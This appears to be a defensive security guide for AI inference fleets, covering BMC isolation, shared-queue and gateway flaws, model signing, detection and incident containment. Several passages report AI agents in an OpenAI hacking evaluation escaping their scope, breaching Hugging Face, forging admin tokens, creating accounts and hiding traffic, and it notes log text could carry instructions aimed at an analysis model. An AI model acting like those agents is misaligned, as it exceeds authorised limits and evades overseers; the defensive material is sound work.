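Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own processor, software and network port. Administrators use it to restart the server, view its screen or reinstall its operating system remotely. It works even when the main machine is off. An intruder who controls the BMC can usually take over the server, and malicious firmware on the BMC can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

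An intruder can also use the BMC to get around every other network rule. On many servers, a program with root can talk to the local BMC without a password and create an account on it. If the BMCs can reach each other, the intruder can go from one server to its BMC, then to another server's BMC, and then into that server. In the example fleet, an open management network would allow 200 × 199 = 39,800 connections between BMCs, none of which the service needs.

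The operator should configure the switches so that each BMC can communicate only with a few management machines. Administrators should reach those machines through a separate login with a second factor. Each BMC needs its own password, because an intruder who obtained a shared one could use it on any other BMC the network let them reach. Where the hardware permits, the operator should also restrict the local connection between the server and its BMC, and set the BMC to use its dedicated port instead of sharing one with ordinary traffic.

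BMC firmware needs patching like other software. In 2025, the US agency CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw, in AMI's widely used MegaRAC firmware, let an attacker skip the login. Because updates often require taking servers out of service, many operators postpone them, and network isolation has to protect the BMCs in the meantime.

The management ports of switches, power equipment, data processing units and the subnet manager belong on this network too. But a fault in the management machines can lock administrators out during an outage, so administrators need a tested backup route that is just as well protected. On rented cloud machines, the provider runs the BMCs, and the customer can only ask how the provider isolates them and whether it checks their firmware between customers.

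### Evidence that segmentation limits spread

Dividing the network can clearly limit an intruder, who can't exploit a service they can't reach. It is much less certain how often real networks match their operators' plans, and how much smaller real intrusions become when the network is divided.

The July 2026 intrusion is useful evidence because the network kept the agents out of Hugging Face's production database. But it is one case, and the agents had plenty of other routes, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the database had been their only way forward.

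Vendors' statements are weaker evidence. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* scores the vLLM flaw 7.5 out of 10, while the flaw's official entry scores it 9.8. Red Hat's score is lower partly because its products restrict vLLM nodes to an isolated network by default. That is a judgement about how customers deploy the software, not a test of whether the isolation holds. The lower score is also less relevant to lateral movement because it assumes that an attacker has to be on a neighbouring network, and an intruder on another inference server already is.

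Other findings suggest that the isolation often fails. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet and says some clearly belonged to production inference servers. Much other software also uses ZeroMQ, so the total is a poor estimate of how many inference servers are exposed. LMCache's Kubernetes example is more worrying because an operator could follow the project's instructions and still expose the server.

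Academic research on RDMA is less commercially motivated, but researchers mostly test their own designs on small systems. A good independent test would put the same intruder in similar fleets with and without segmentation and count the servers it reached in each. Few such results have been published. There is good reason to expect segmentation to help, but too little data to predict by how much.

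### Connections that have to stay open

Segmentation can't stop an intruder from misusing a connection that the service needs. The example fleet still has 1,100 connections after the changes. Of these, 300 are between servers that share a model, and the other 800 connect the servers to the queue, the model store, DNS and the monitoring system. A harmful message to the queue looks the same as a normal one at the network level.

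The Hacker News points out that a firewall reduces the risk from the LMCache flaw but doesn't remove it, because any machine that can still connect can run code on the cache server. If all 100 servers in cluster A used one cache server, a correct network rule would have to admit all 100, including the one the intruder controls.

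## Securing the queues, registries and gateways that servers share

After the operator divides the example fleet's network, all 200 servers still connect to the same request queue. A server in cluster A can't open a connection to one in cluster B, but it can put a message in the queue that the other server will read. Any shared service can link servers this way, because each server is allowed to connect to it.

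The danger depends on what the service holds. Read access to a queue or cache exposes other users' prompts. Write access to an image registry or model store is more serious, because other servers run those images and load those models. A gateway often holds keys to accounts outside the fleet.

### Replicate's request queue

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers testing the model-hosting company Replicate reached a shared queue from a pod with few privileges. They uploaded their own model package and ran code as root inside its container. The pod wasn't privileged, so they couldn't easily escape to the node. It also had no service account token, so they couldn't use the cluster's control plane.

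A neighbouring container in the pod had an open connection to Redis, a data store that many companies use as a queue. Containers in a pod share a network connection, and the model's container had permission to inspect and alter the traffic, which Replicate hadn't encrypted. The researchers didn't have the Redis password, but the neighbouring container had already logged in, so they inserted their own commands into its connection and Redis accepted them.

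The queue held requests from many customers. Each entry identified the model and contained the customer's prompt, some details about the customer and an address for progress notifications. The researchers sent a request from another of their own accounts and changed the notification address in its queue entry. Their server then received the prompt and the model's reply, and they showed that they could alter the reply. An attacker could have done the same to other customers, or sent questions to those customers' private models.

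Wiz reported the problem in January 2024 and says no customer data was compromised. Replicate deployed a full fix within 24 hours, according to nickstenning's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. The fix encrypted all internal traffic and removed certain network privileges from the model containers.

Either change would probably have blocked this route, but neither keeps customers separate within the queue. Wiz researchers also found the password to a shared queue at Replicate by escaping to a node through the NVIDIA toolkit flaw, so operators should also limit what a client can do after it logs in.

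### The registry behind Hugging Face Spaces

The image registry behind Hugging Face Spaces had a similar problem, since one customer's build could overwrite other customers' images. Wiz found that a customer's code could run during the build and connect to the registry. Finished applications ran in a separate, restricted environment. Wiz doesn't report changing anyone else's image.

The operator's map should therefore include build machines, even though they never handle user requests. They need at least as much isolation as the servers that run the finished images, and each build should be able to write only to its own part of the registry.

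### Attacks on LiteLLM gateways

A single gateway, such as LiteLLM, can hold a key for every model provider a company uses, process every prompt and reply, and connect to internal tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data.

The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* reports that 294 public gateways accepted the example admin key in Wiz's February 2026 scan, and that 191 of them had no key set and would have accepted anything. Older versions treated every caller as an administrator if no key was set.

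An administrator can make LiteLLM forward requests to any address, including the metadata service. In Wiz's tests, this returned the gateway's cloud credentials even when the metadata service required a session token, because the gateway could forward the necessary headers. LiteLLM has no fix for this because its developers treat administrators as trusted. This is reasonable when the gateway has a strong admin key, but not when the key is public. Blocking the gateway's pod from reaching the metadata service prevents this credential theft in both cases. The Hacker News knew of no real attack that used this method.

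Wiz and LiteLLM also disagree about CVE-2026-59821, a flaw that let an administrator run code as root inside the gateway's container. LiteLLM rated its severity 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker needs a highly privileged account. Shriki points out that anyone can get that access on a gateway that uses the example key.

Attackers could exploit another flaw, CVE-2026-59822, without a valid key. LiteLLM's MCP interface accepted meaningless login tokens, which let a caller use any connected tool that the operator had opened to all users. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways and saw attackers exploit it on its own decoys. LiteLLM has patched both flaws.

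*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM gateways in which intruders collected credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports credential theft and mining on Wiz's decoys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* reports that Amazon's decoys recorded attackers using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool, to search for API keys in LiteLLM and in Dify, a platform for building AI applications. The decoy records don't measure how many real companies lost keys.

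Bifrost, another AI gateway, had a similar kind of flaw to LiteLLM's. Attackers could run commands without credentials if the operator had turned off authentication for Bifrost's management functions (The Hacker News, *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials*, 2026).

### The MLflow flaw

MLflow is an open-source platform for tracking, storing and deploying models. Its model registry can notify another program when a model changes by sending a message to a web address. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) describes a flaw in the function that tests these notifications. MLflow checked that the address was permitted but followed redirects without checking where they led. A caller could therefore supply a permitted address that redirected to the metadata service, and MLflow would return the service's response.

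MITRE's record lists every version before 3.15.0 as affected and describes the function as needing no login. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) is more precise, dating the flaw to version 3.3.0 and describing the function as open without credentials only when the operator hadn't enabled authentication. Enabling authentication would therefore have kept outsiders away from the function, though a logged-in user might still have been able to misuse it.

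CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 19, 2026, two days after MITRE published the record. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that attackers were using it to steal credentials and secrets. The security company watchTowr told Cyber Daily that its decoys had recorded attempts to steal credentials and secrets from cloud-hosted MLflow systems, but neither report names a victim.

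A stolen MLflow identity could be especially useful for lateral movement if it can write to the model store, because an intruder could then replace a model that many inference servers load.

### What an inference server needs from each service

Most shared services give an inference server more access than it needs. The table shows a reasonable minimum for the example fleet.

| Service | Access to allow | Access to refuse | What an intruder on the server can still do |
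| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request queue | Receive assigned requests and return replies | Listing or changing other requests | Read those requests and falsify the replies |
| KV cache | Read and write entries for its own model and tenant | Other tenants' entries | Read or corrupt that tenant's entries |
| Image registry | None for the pod, read-only for the node | Writing | Download images after escaping to the node |
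| Model store | Read the model it serves | Writing, and reading other models | Copy that model |
| Gateway | None, if replies return through the queue | The management functions | Send harmful content in a reply |

Each service should require a login, even from internal callers, and encrypt its connections. Encryption prevents an intruder elsewhere on the network from reading the traffic or inserting commands into it, but it doesn't restrict an intruder on the inference server, who can use that server's login.

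### Dividing the request queue

A separate queue for each tenant limits an intruder only if the operator also divides the servers among tenants. If every server works for every tenant, each one needs access to all the queues.

Dividing the servers can be expensive. A rule of thumb from queueing theory is that a service with enough work to keep a servers busy on average needs about a + 2√a servers to avoid long waits. If the whole fleet has enough work for 160 servers, it needs

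160 + 2√160 ≈ 185

If ten equal tenants use separate servers, each has enough work for 16 servers and needs 16 + 2√16 = 24. The total is 240, about 30% more than if they shared servers.

A cheaper design keeps one pool of servers and puts a dispatcher between them and the queue. The dispatcher sends each server only the requests it should answer, so an attacker who compromises a server can read only the prompts sent to that server. The dispatcher can still read every prompt, but it is easier to protect than 200 inference servers because it runs no models and loads no model files.

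The gateway can also sign each request, including the notification address. Changing the address in the queue, as the researchers did at Replicate, would then invalidate the signature. Servers need only the public key to check signatures, so an intruder on a server couldn't sign new requests. The messages should use a format that holds only data, rather than pickle.

The queue software needs patching too. Wiz's *RediShell* (2025) describes a Redis flaw that let a script escape its restrictions and run code on the host, where an intruder could steal credentials for other cloud services. Redis released patches on October 3, 2025. SecurityWeek quotes Wiz's warning that internal Redis servers often lack authentication, so any machine on the local network can connect. ChannelLife also lists precautions such as running Redis without root privileges and turning off scripts if the service doesn't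 need them. The researchers at Replicate used a script to alter the queue, so turning scripts off would at least have made their test harder.

Shared KV caches need similar limits. On October 6, 2026, a GitHub user alleged that LMCache let callers without a login read different tenants' cached data. LMCache's maintainers hadn't confirmed this when The Hacker News reported it the next day. An operator who can't verify that a cache separates tenants can run a separate cache server for each tenant, but will lose some of the savings from sharing.

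### Signing images and models

Read-only access stops a compromised inference server from changing a stored image or model, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over the storage system. Signatures help even then, because servers can use them to detect a changed file without trusting the storage system.

The build system computes a checksum for each container image and signs it with a private key. Each cluster has the matching public key, and an admission policy blocks any image without a valid signature. Deployment files should identify an image by its checksum, since someone with write access to the registry can attach a familiar name to a different image. Sigstore, a set of open-source tools, supports signing container images, and the Open Source Security Foundation has a related project for models.

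A model consists of many files, so the operator signs a list of their checksums. The list should include the configuration, templates and any Python code as well as the weights. Before loading the model, the server verifies the signature on the list and then compares each file's checksum with the one listed. It needs to check the same copy it will load, because someone could replace a file on a shared disk between checking and loading.

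Checking a very large model takes time. If one processor core can check 2 GB per second, checking Kimi K3's 1,561 GB takes about 13 minutes. Eight cores would need less than two minutes if the storage could supply data fast enough.

A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe. An old image with a known flaw still has its original signature, so the operator also needs a list of versions that servers may run. An intruder who controls the release process can get a valid signature on a harmful file.

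In October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline published a harmful version of the software. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an administrative key that the company accidentally put in a public code repository in May. Staff deleted the file about three hours later but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to take over an internal tool for coding agents. The tool needed access to only a few repositories, but it held a GitHub token with owner rights over all of LiteLLM's code.

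The attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens and change the release instructions so the pipeline would build from a lookalike copy of the source code. The attacker then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed the rule that week to publish fixes more often. Wang acknowledges that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

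The pipeline published the release to the public Python package index and to container registries on October 21. LiteLLM froze the package after about an hour and three quarters and removed the container images about an hour later. By then the package had about 49,000 downloads, according to Wiz's figure in Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. (Automated systems often download a package repeatedly, so the number of affected organisations is probably much smaller.)

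The program in the release collected credentials. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models these gave access to. Martin reports that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Waiting a few days before installing routine upgrades would have protected LiteLLM's users, but checking for its signature wouldn't have, because the genuine pipeline built the release. An operator can combine the two controls by waiting, reviewing each release, and then signing it with a key kept on a separate hardware device. Its servers would then reject any file without the operator's signature, even if someone else had signed it.

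### Keeping keys out of the gateway

An operator can reduce the number of keys a gateway stores. If a cloud provider hosts the model, the gateway can often use a workload identity instead of a key. For other providers, a separate proxy can add the key to each outgoing request and send the request only to that provider's address. A spending limit on each key caps how much an intruder in the gateway could still spend.

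An older flaw in MLflow shows why keys shouldn't be in the gateway's environment variables. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4035*, versions before 3.11.0 let a user enter the name of an environment variable where the gateway expected an API key. The gateway then looked up the variable and sent its value to an address the user could choose. In default installations, this didn't require a login.

The gateway's management functions should be on an internal address that only administrators can reach, and should require a long random key. The operator can also restrict the gateway's outgoing connections to only the model providers and tools it uses, which stops an intruder from using it as a relay to other internal systems.

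### Encrypting requests to chosen servers

With all these controls, the gateway and the dispatcher can still read every prompt. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which the company announced in 2024 for AI requests that its phones and computers can't handle themselves, limits this access to a few servers for each request. It works roughly as follows:

1. The user's device receives a list of a few available servers, with a public key and a signed record of the software running on each one.
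2. The device checks that this software appears in a public log, which outsiders can inspect.
3. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Their private keys stay inside security chips.
4. The request goes through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address from Apple. It carries a single-use token that proves the user may use the service without identifying them.
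5. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted reply and deletes the data.

The systems that route the request can't read it. They also can't identify the sender, so an intruder can't easily direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

Suppose that 100 servers run the same model and each device encrypts its request to four of them at random. An intruder who controls one server, and can intercept all the traffic, can read 4% of requests. With five compromised servers, the chance that at least one of the four is among them is

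1 − (95 × 94 × 93 × 92) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 19%

By comparison, an intruder with access to a shared, unencrypted queue can read all of them.

This protection depends on the security chips keeping their keys secret, the servers being chosen fairly, and the relay company not helping Apple identify users. Someone also has to examine the published software. The signed record shows which software a server started with, but an intruder could exploit an undiscovered flaw in that software after the server starts, and the record might still look correct.

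Apple uses the system in production and publishes software for researchers to inspect. Google and Meta announced services with similar aims in 2025. The design is harder for an ordinary inference fleet to adopt, because the user's software has to check the servers and encrypt the request. A gateway that can't read prompts also can't filter them for abuse or choose a server that already has the relevant KV cache. If servers share their caches, more of them can access data from each request.

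### Weights on a compromised server

Encrypting requests doesn't protect the model. Every server needs the model's weights to answer any request, and Jain and colleagues point out that these weights are unencrypted in GPU memory even under confidential computing. The GPU restricts who can read that memory instead of encrypting it, because decrypting the weights at each step would be too slow.

Inference engines also store weights in large continuous blocks and read them in a predictable order, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and reconstruct the model. CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, scatters and rearranges the weights to make such a copy much harder to use, and it slows the engine very little. It is meant to defend against attackers outside the serving system, such as another tenant on the same hardware or someone who taps the connection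 to the GPU. It doesn't protect against an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system, because they could read the map that shows where the weights are.

If the server's model-store credential still works, an intruder can use it to download the weights and may not need to read GPU memory. The operator can limit this by letting each server read only the files it needs, and only while it starts. A server in cluster A would then have access to about a quarter of its model. But its three partners hold the other three quarters and act on its messages, so the intruder may be able to get those from them.

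## Detecting spread, containing it and testing the defences

Even a well-divided fleet leaves some connections that an intruder can misuse, so the operator also has to detect and stop that misuse. In the summer of 2026, monitoring tools at Hugging Face and OpenAI picked up suspicious activity, but neither company acted on it soon enough. Deciding which unusual events needed an urgent response was harder than detecting them.

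### Signals and where to find them

Five kinds of event are worth watching for in almost any inference fleet.

| Event | Where to look | Ordinary activity that looks similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pod asks the metadata service for its node's credentials | A sensor on the node | Older programs that still get credentials this way |
| Someone uses a token or cloud credential from an unfamiliar place | The cluster's audit log or the cloud account's activity log | A new proxy or office address |
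| A new privileged pod starts | The cluster's audit log | A driver upgrade |
| One identity is active in several clusters | The audit logs of all the clusters, side by side | A central deployment tool |
| A server sends unusual outbound traffic | Network and DNS logs | Downloads of models and packages |

The audit log records the requests that the control plane receives. On many clusters the operator has to turn it on. Each log should go promptly to a separate account that no cluster identity can change, because an intruder with administrator rights could otherwise delete the log.

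These logs have gaps. Amazon's activity log records what someone does with a node's credentials, but not the pod's request for them. RDMA transfers don't appear in ordinary network logs. A harmful message in the request queue appears only in the queue's own log, if the queue has one.

Elastic matched each stage of the July 2026 intrusion to alarms in its own products. Its software monitors the worker for programs that start a shell, launch a download tool or collect credentials. It checks the Kubernetes audit log for reads of secrets, requests for service account tokens, queries about an account's permissions, and new pods that are privileged or mount the node's disk. It also checks Amazon's activity log for identities used from a new network or from several addresses.

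This is a vendor's view of what was detectable, and Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage. Elastic replayed the attack using public reports and mock data, so it couldn't measure how many false alarms the same rules would have raised at Hugging Face. An alarm on new processes would have missed the agents' first success, because the worker read the local files without starting another program.

Decoy credentials avoid many false alarms because no legitimate program should use them. The operator leaves a fake key on each server and gets an alert if anyone tries it. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends using decoys widely because AI agents can't easily tell them from real credentials. But a decoy works only if the intruder tries it, and nobody used the fake keys that Hammouchi and Lenzini planted in their honeypot.

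### Why AI fleets bury the signals

As in the Azure attack, package installations and requests for cloud credentials are routine in a fleet that starts pods all day, so people soon learn to ignore alarms about them.

Elastic recommends filtering such events by the program that caused them and the machine's role, but still alerting on outcomes such as stolen credentials, even when an approved program is responsible. An operator can also make the routine events rare. If the container image already includes every package the pod needs, any package installation in a running pod is suspicious, and so is any pod's request to the metadata service once the operator has blocked that access.

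Outbound traffic is harder to judge because an intruder can use reputable websites. At Hugging Face, the agents' control program fetched its instructions from a public dataset on the company's own site, according to OpenAI. The agents also used text-sharing sites and more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that captures web requests. noze points out that alarms based on a site's reputation wouldn't have caught this traffic.

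The timing was more distinctive, because the program checked for new commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day on each worker. Defenders could spot that pattern in a log of connection times without reading the contents of the traffic, although a more careful intruder would vary the interval.

### How the two companies noticed

Several of Hugging Face's tools produced signals during the intrusion, including software that watches running programs and a system that collects and compares logs. In its first notice, Hugging Face said a language model sorting its security alerts had helped link these signals and reveal the compromise.

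Accounts differ on what went wrong before that. noze writes that the signals were never connected during the attack, while techtrenches.dev says the software connected them but did not alert the on-call team. Both agree that nobody received an alert with the severity it needed. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team cut network access. That was about 57.5 hours after a worker first returned its private settings.

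The many failed attempts made the successful ones harder to spot. Hugging Face's team had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new routes, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. SANS notes that the individual probes fell below escalation thresholds.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop its agents. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation and found that agents were using a software package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as one of several missed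 warnings.

The responders had correctly identified the source, but they were wrong to treat a known source as safe. Staff running an inference fleet can easily make the same mistake if they trace an alert to the deployment tool and close it without checking whether an intruder is using that tool.

On July 19, a tool detected unusual requests from the package store's machine identities. This alert finally led OpenAI to its agents, and the next day OpenAI connected them to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

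### Combining weak signals

Suppose a detection rule gives one false alarm a month on each server. The example fleet of 200 servers would then have 2,400 false alarms a year. If there is one real intrusion a year, only about one alarm in 2,400 is real.

Now suppose that a second rule is equally noisy but unrelated to the first, and the operator responds only when both fire on the same server within ten minutes. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, and the second alarm can come up to ten minutes before or after the first. The number of false alarms falls to

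2,400 × 20 / 43,200 ≈ 1.1 a year

That is an enormous improvement, but a patient intruder can avoid it. At Hugging Face, nearly ten hours passed between the agents' reading of the pod's token and their privileged pod. Extending the window to ten hours would allow the rule to link those events, and would raise the false alarms to

2,400 × 1,200 / 43,200 ≈ 67 a year

Real signals are also correlated. One software update can make 100 servers install packages and request credentials at the same time, setting off both rules on all of them. Combining events with different innocent causes helps, such as a metadata request from a pod and the use of the node's credentials from an outside address. The operator should also link events by identity, since an intruder who steals a token on one server may use it from another.

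### What has to happen automatically

In the Azure case, credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after the harmful package arrived. Someone who answers a page in five minutes would be too late to prevent the theft. Logs can add further delay, because they may reach a central system several minutes after the event. The first response therefore has to come from software, preferably running on or near the node.

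Even an automatic response may be too slow to prevent the theft of credentials. According to OpenAI, the agents' control program at Hugging Face uploaded the node's temporary credentials as soon as it started on a worker. A defender should assume that an intruder has already copied anything readable on the server, and use the automatic response to limit what the intruder can do next.

People still have time to prevent much of the damage. The agents took those ten hours to reach the node, or 4 hours and 53 minutes by the count in Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which seems to start from a later event. By either count, removing the storage driver's excess rights within an hour would have closed their route to the node. This is a reason to answer pages quickly, but future intruders may be faster, so defenders can't rely on having as much time.

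The best automatic actions are narrow and easy to reverse. Software can stop sending requests to the suspect server and block its new connections, except to a machine that collects evidence. In cluster A, it has to do this for all four servers that share a model, and block connections on the storage, RDMA and management networks as well as the ordinary one.

Cutting off an identity automatically is riskier because all 25 copies of the large model in cluster A may share one cloud role. Amazon lets an operator reject every temporary credential issued to a role before a chosen time, but healthy servers using that role also lose access until they get new credentials. Unless each server has its own identity, a person should usually decide whether to cut it off.

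### The cost of a false alarm

Taking a GPU server out of service interrupts the requests it is handling, and a large model can take many minutes to load again. Whether the interruption is worthwhile depends on the chance p that the alarm is real, the cost C of a false isolation, and the loss L that isolation would prevent if the alarm is real. Isolation pays when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose, for illustration, that a false isolation costs $1,000 and a real intrusion would cost $1 million. Isolation is then worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the alarm is real, is above about 0.1%. The single noisy rule from the earlier example is below that threshold, because only 0.04% of its alarms are real. The pair of rules with a ten-hour window is well above it, with about one real alarm in 68, or 1.5%, if a real intrusion sets off both rules. The loss from a serious intrusion is so much larger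 than the cost of a short outage that an imperfect alarm can justify isolating one server.

An alarm can't justify isolating the whole fleet, because a badly written rule might fire on every server after an update, and an intruder might deliberately trigger alarms to shut down the service. A sensible limit is to isolate at most two groups of four servers in cluster A at a time, or 8% of its capacity. If more alarms arrive, the software can restrict outbound connections across the cluster and page someone to decide whether to isolate more servers.

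### The order of containment

Containment works best in roughly this order:

1. Isolate the server and preserve its evidence.
2. Cut off its identities.
3. Rotate (replace) every secret it could read.
4. Rebuild the affected nodes.
5. Check the registries and models.
6. Search for accounts and other access that the intruder created.

Isolation comes first because an intruder who is still on the server may capture any new passwords the operator sets.

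The isolated server should stay switched on until someone has copied its memory, which may contain the intruder's programs and encryption keys. At Hugging Face, the agents had encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the agents' key. Investigators also relied on logs from the agents' outside sandbox, which they obtained while stopping the intrusion. Restarting or deleting a pod too early can destroy the equivalent evidence. (On a GPU server, most GPU memory holds model weights, so main memory is the priority. The copy will contain users' prompts and needs strict protection.)

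If the intruder is already using stolen credentials in another cluster, blocking those credentials is more urgent than making a complete copy of the server's memory. Kubernetes stops accepting a pod's token after someone deletes the pod, but removing the service account's permissions has a similar effect and keeps the pod available for investigation.

Responders have to replace every secret the server could read, including those the intruder doesn't appear to have used. HiddenLayer, a security company, found that the agents had left stolen credentials in public repositories. One Amazon session credential was valid for another three or four hours when the agents posted it, and a database password had no expiry date. Anyone who found the files could have tried the credentials. The map of the fleet gives responders a list of secrets to start from.

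Replacing signing keys deserves priority, because an intruder with the old key can forge a token and get back in even after the operator rebuilds every machine. OpenAI's agents stole a key from its package store on July 13. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation found the key material in the store's cache, forged an administrator token and regained control. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a program running on the target.

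Before rebuilding, the operator should verify the checksum of the image the new nodes will use. OpenAI's agents had placed their own container image in the package store's cache under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it, but a machine that restarted and downloaded the image by name could have. A full review of the registry and model store can wait until after the rebuild, as long as the new nodes load only files that responders have already checked. Responders should also discard shared folders of compiled code and any KV cache that the compromised server could write to.

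The search for new accounts comes near the end because an intruder can keep creating them while any access remains. Responders should still disable suspicious accounts as soon as they see them. An account created by an intruder has its own credentials and can keep working after everyone else's are rotated. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts and six pods that the agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. Responders should also look for machines newly enrolled in the private network, added SSH keys, scheduled jobs and public load balancers, which the agents had also created.

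Putting a service back online too soon can undo this work. OpenAI had already rebuilt the package store on July 6, after finding an earlier compromise, and had blocked the flaw the agents had used. The agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store about 47 hours after it came online. The repair closed one route, but the managers responsible for the response hadn't recognised that agents were coordinating through the store and would keep looking for other routes.

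### Using AI to read the attack logs

Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, decode hidden commands and list the credentials involved. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to noze, Hugging Face named two Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Fable, in its timeline and said their filters treated studying an exploit the same as launching one.

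Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. It says this let it finish in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, though it doesn't argue against safety filters in general.

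This is easier for an inference operator than for most companies because it already has the hardware. However, the analysis server should be outside the affected clusters, and its copy of the model should predate the intrusion. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends testing the chosen model on real malicious material, because a model that handles a tidy sample may refuse the real logs. Open-source models could also become harder to obtain. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on them.

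The analysis model's conclusions need checking. SANS describes Hugging Face's logs as full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like malicious software. An attacker could also leave instructions in the logs for the model to ignore certain events. The model should therefore have no credentials and no ability to change anything, and an investigator should confirm important findings in the original records.

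### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset workers, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also introduced stricter admission controls. Its new alerting system pages someone within minutes of a severe signal on any day of the week, which addresses the weekend delay.

As part of broader changes to its research systems, OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around the virtual machine and the cluster. It is adding sensors on the machines, decoys that trigger alarms, and software that regularly tests whether the controls still work. It is also building a way to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

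OpenAI's most important change may be that it now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. This makes pausing the default when they are unsure, whereas in June the evaluation kept running because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody answers the page.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what to look for. Hugging Face could not have used this control itself, because an operator can't read the reasoning of an outside attacker's agents.

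Thirty minutes is a reasonable deadline for a person to decide whether to stop a large job if software has already restricted the suspicious server. The software has to act first because an attacker can steal a token in less than thirty minutes.

### Testing with one server already lost

An operator can measure all of this with an assumed-breach test, in which authorised testers start with control of one server. This leaves them more time to examine what would happen after a break-in. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes an approach that starts from the fact that a broken control looks the same as a working one until something tests it.

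Before the test, the operator and testers agree in writing on the starting server, the systems they may touch, the hours, and who can stop the exercise. The testers use marked test data and avoid customers' prompts. They also need permission from the owner of any outside service involved. A few people outside the response team should know about the test, so they can prevent a real shutdown without revealing the test to the responders.

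AI agents can test many more combinations than people can, but a written scope won't contain them. Sophos, a security company, warns that an agent may attack an operator's suppliers without the suppliers' permission. The operator should enforce the scope with a closed network and credentials that work only on approved targets. OpenAI's evaluation shows that even those limits need close monitoring.

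The test then has three main measurements:

- Reach is the number of other servers and shared services on which the testers can prove access, for example by reading a harmless marker file. The operator compares this with the map. Any access missing from the map is a finding, even if it leads nowhere important.
- Time to detection runs from the first test action until a responder recognises it as a possible intrusion. An automatic alert that nobody opens doesn't stop this clock.
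- Time to revocation runs from detection until the last copied credential stops working. The testers have to try each copy themselves, since a service may keep accepting a credential after a console lists it as cancelled.

The operator should measure reach and detection in separate runs. If responders stop the testers after ten minutes, the operator learns little about how far a quieter intruder could have gone. At least one detection run should take place at night or on a weekend.

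The following pass marks are judgements about what suits the example fleet, not industry standards. An operator with fewer staff or less valuable data could reasonably choose others.

| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers under the testers' control, including the first | Four in cluster A, one in cluster B | Only servers that share a model should trust each other |
| Automatic block on new outbound connections | 30 seconds | It leaves some margin in an attack as fast as the 86-second case |
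| A person begins investigating | 15 minutes, at any hour | The July 2026 intrusion spread on a Saturday |
| The server's own identities stop working | 30 minutes | These are the first credentials an intruder is likely to use |
| All other secrets it could read stop working | Two hours | The agents went from a node to other clusters in under three |
| Planted test events that raise an alarm | All of them | A missed event may mean that a log has stopped arriving |

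A fleet can pass on reach and fail on detection, or the reverse, and a single averaged score would hide which one failed. The operator should also count false isolations between tests, because a very sensitive rule can easily meet the 30-second mark but cause so many false isolations that engineers eventually turn it off.

One successful test is weak evidence that a response is reliable. If the response works in ten out of ten independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row. Full exercises are impractical to repeat that often, but software can plant a harmless test event every day and check that the right alarm arrives.

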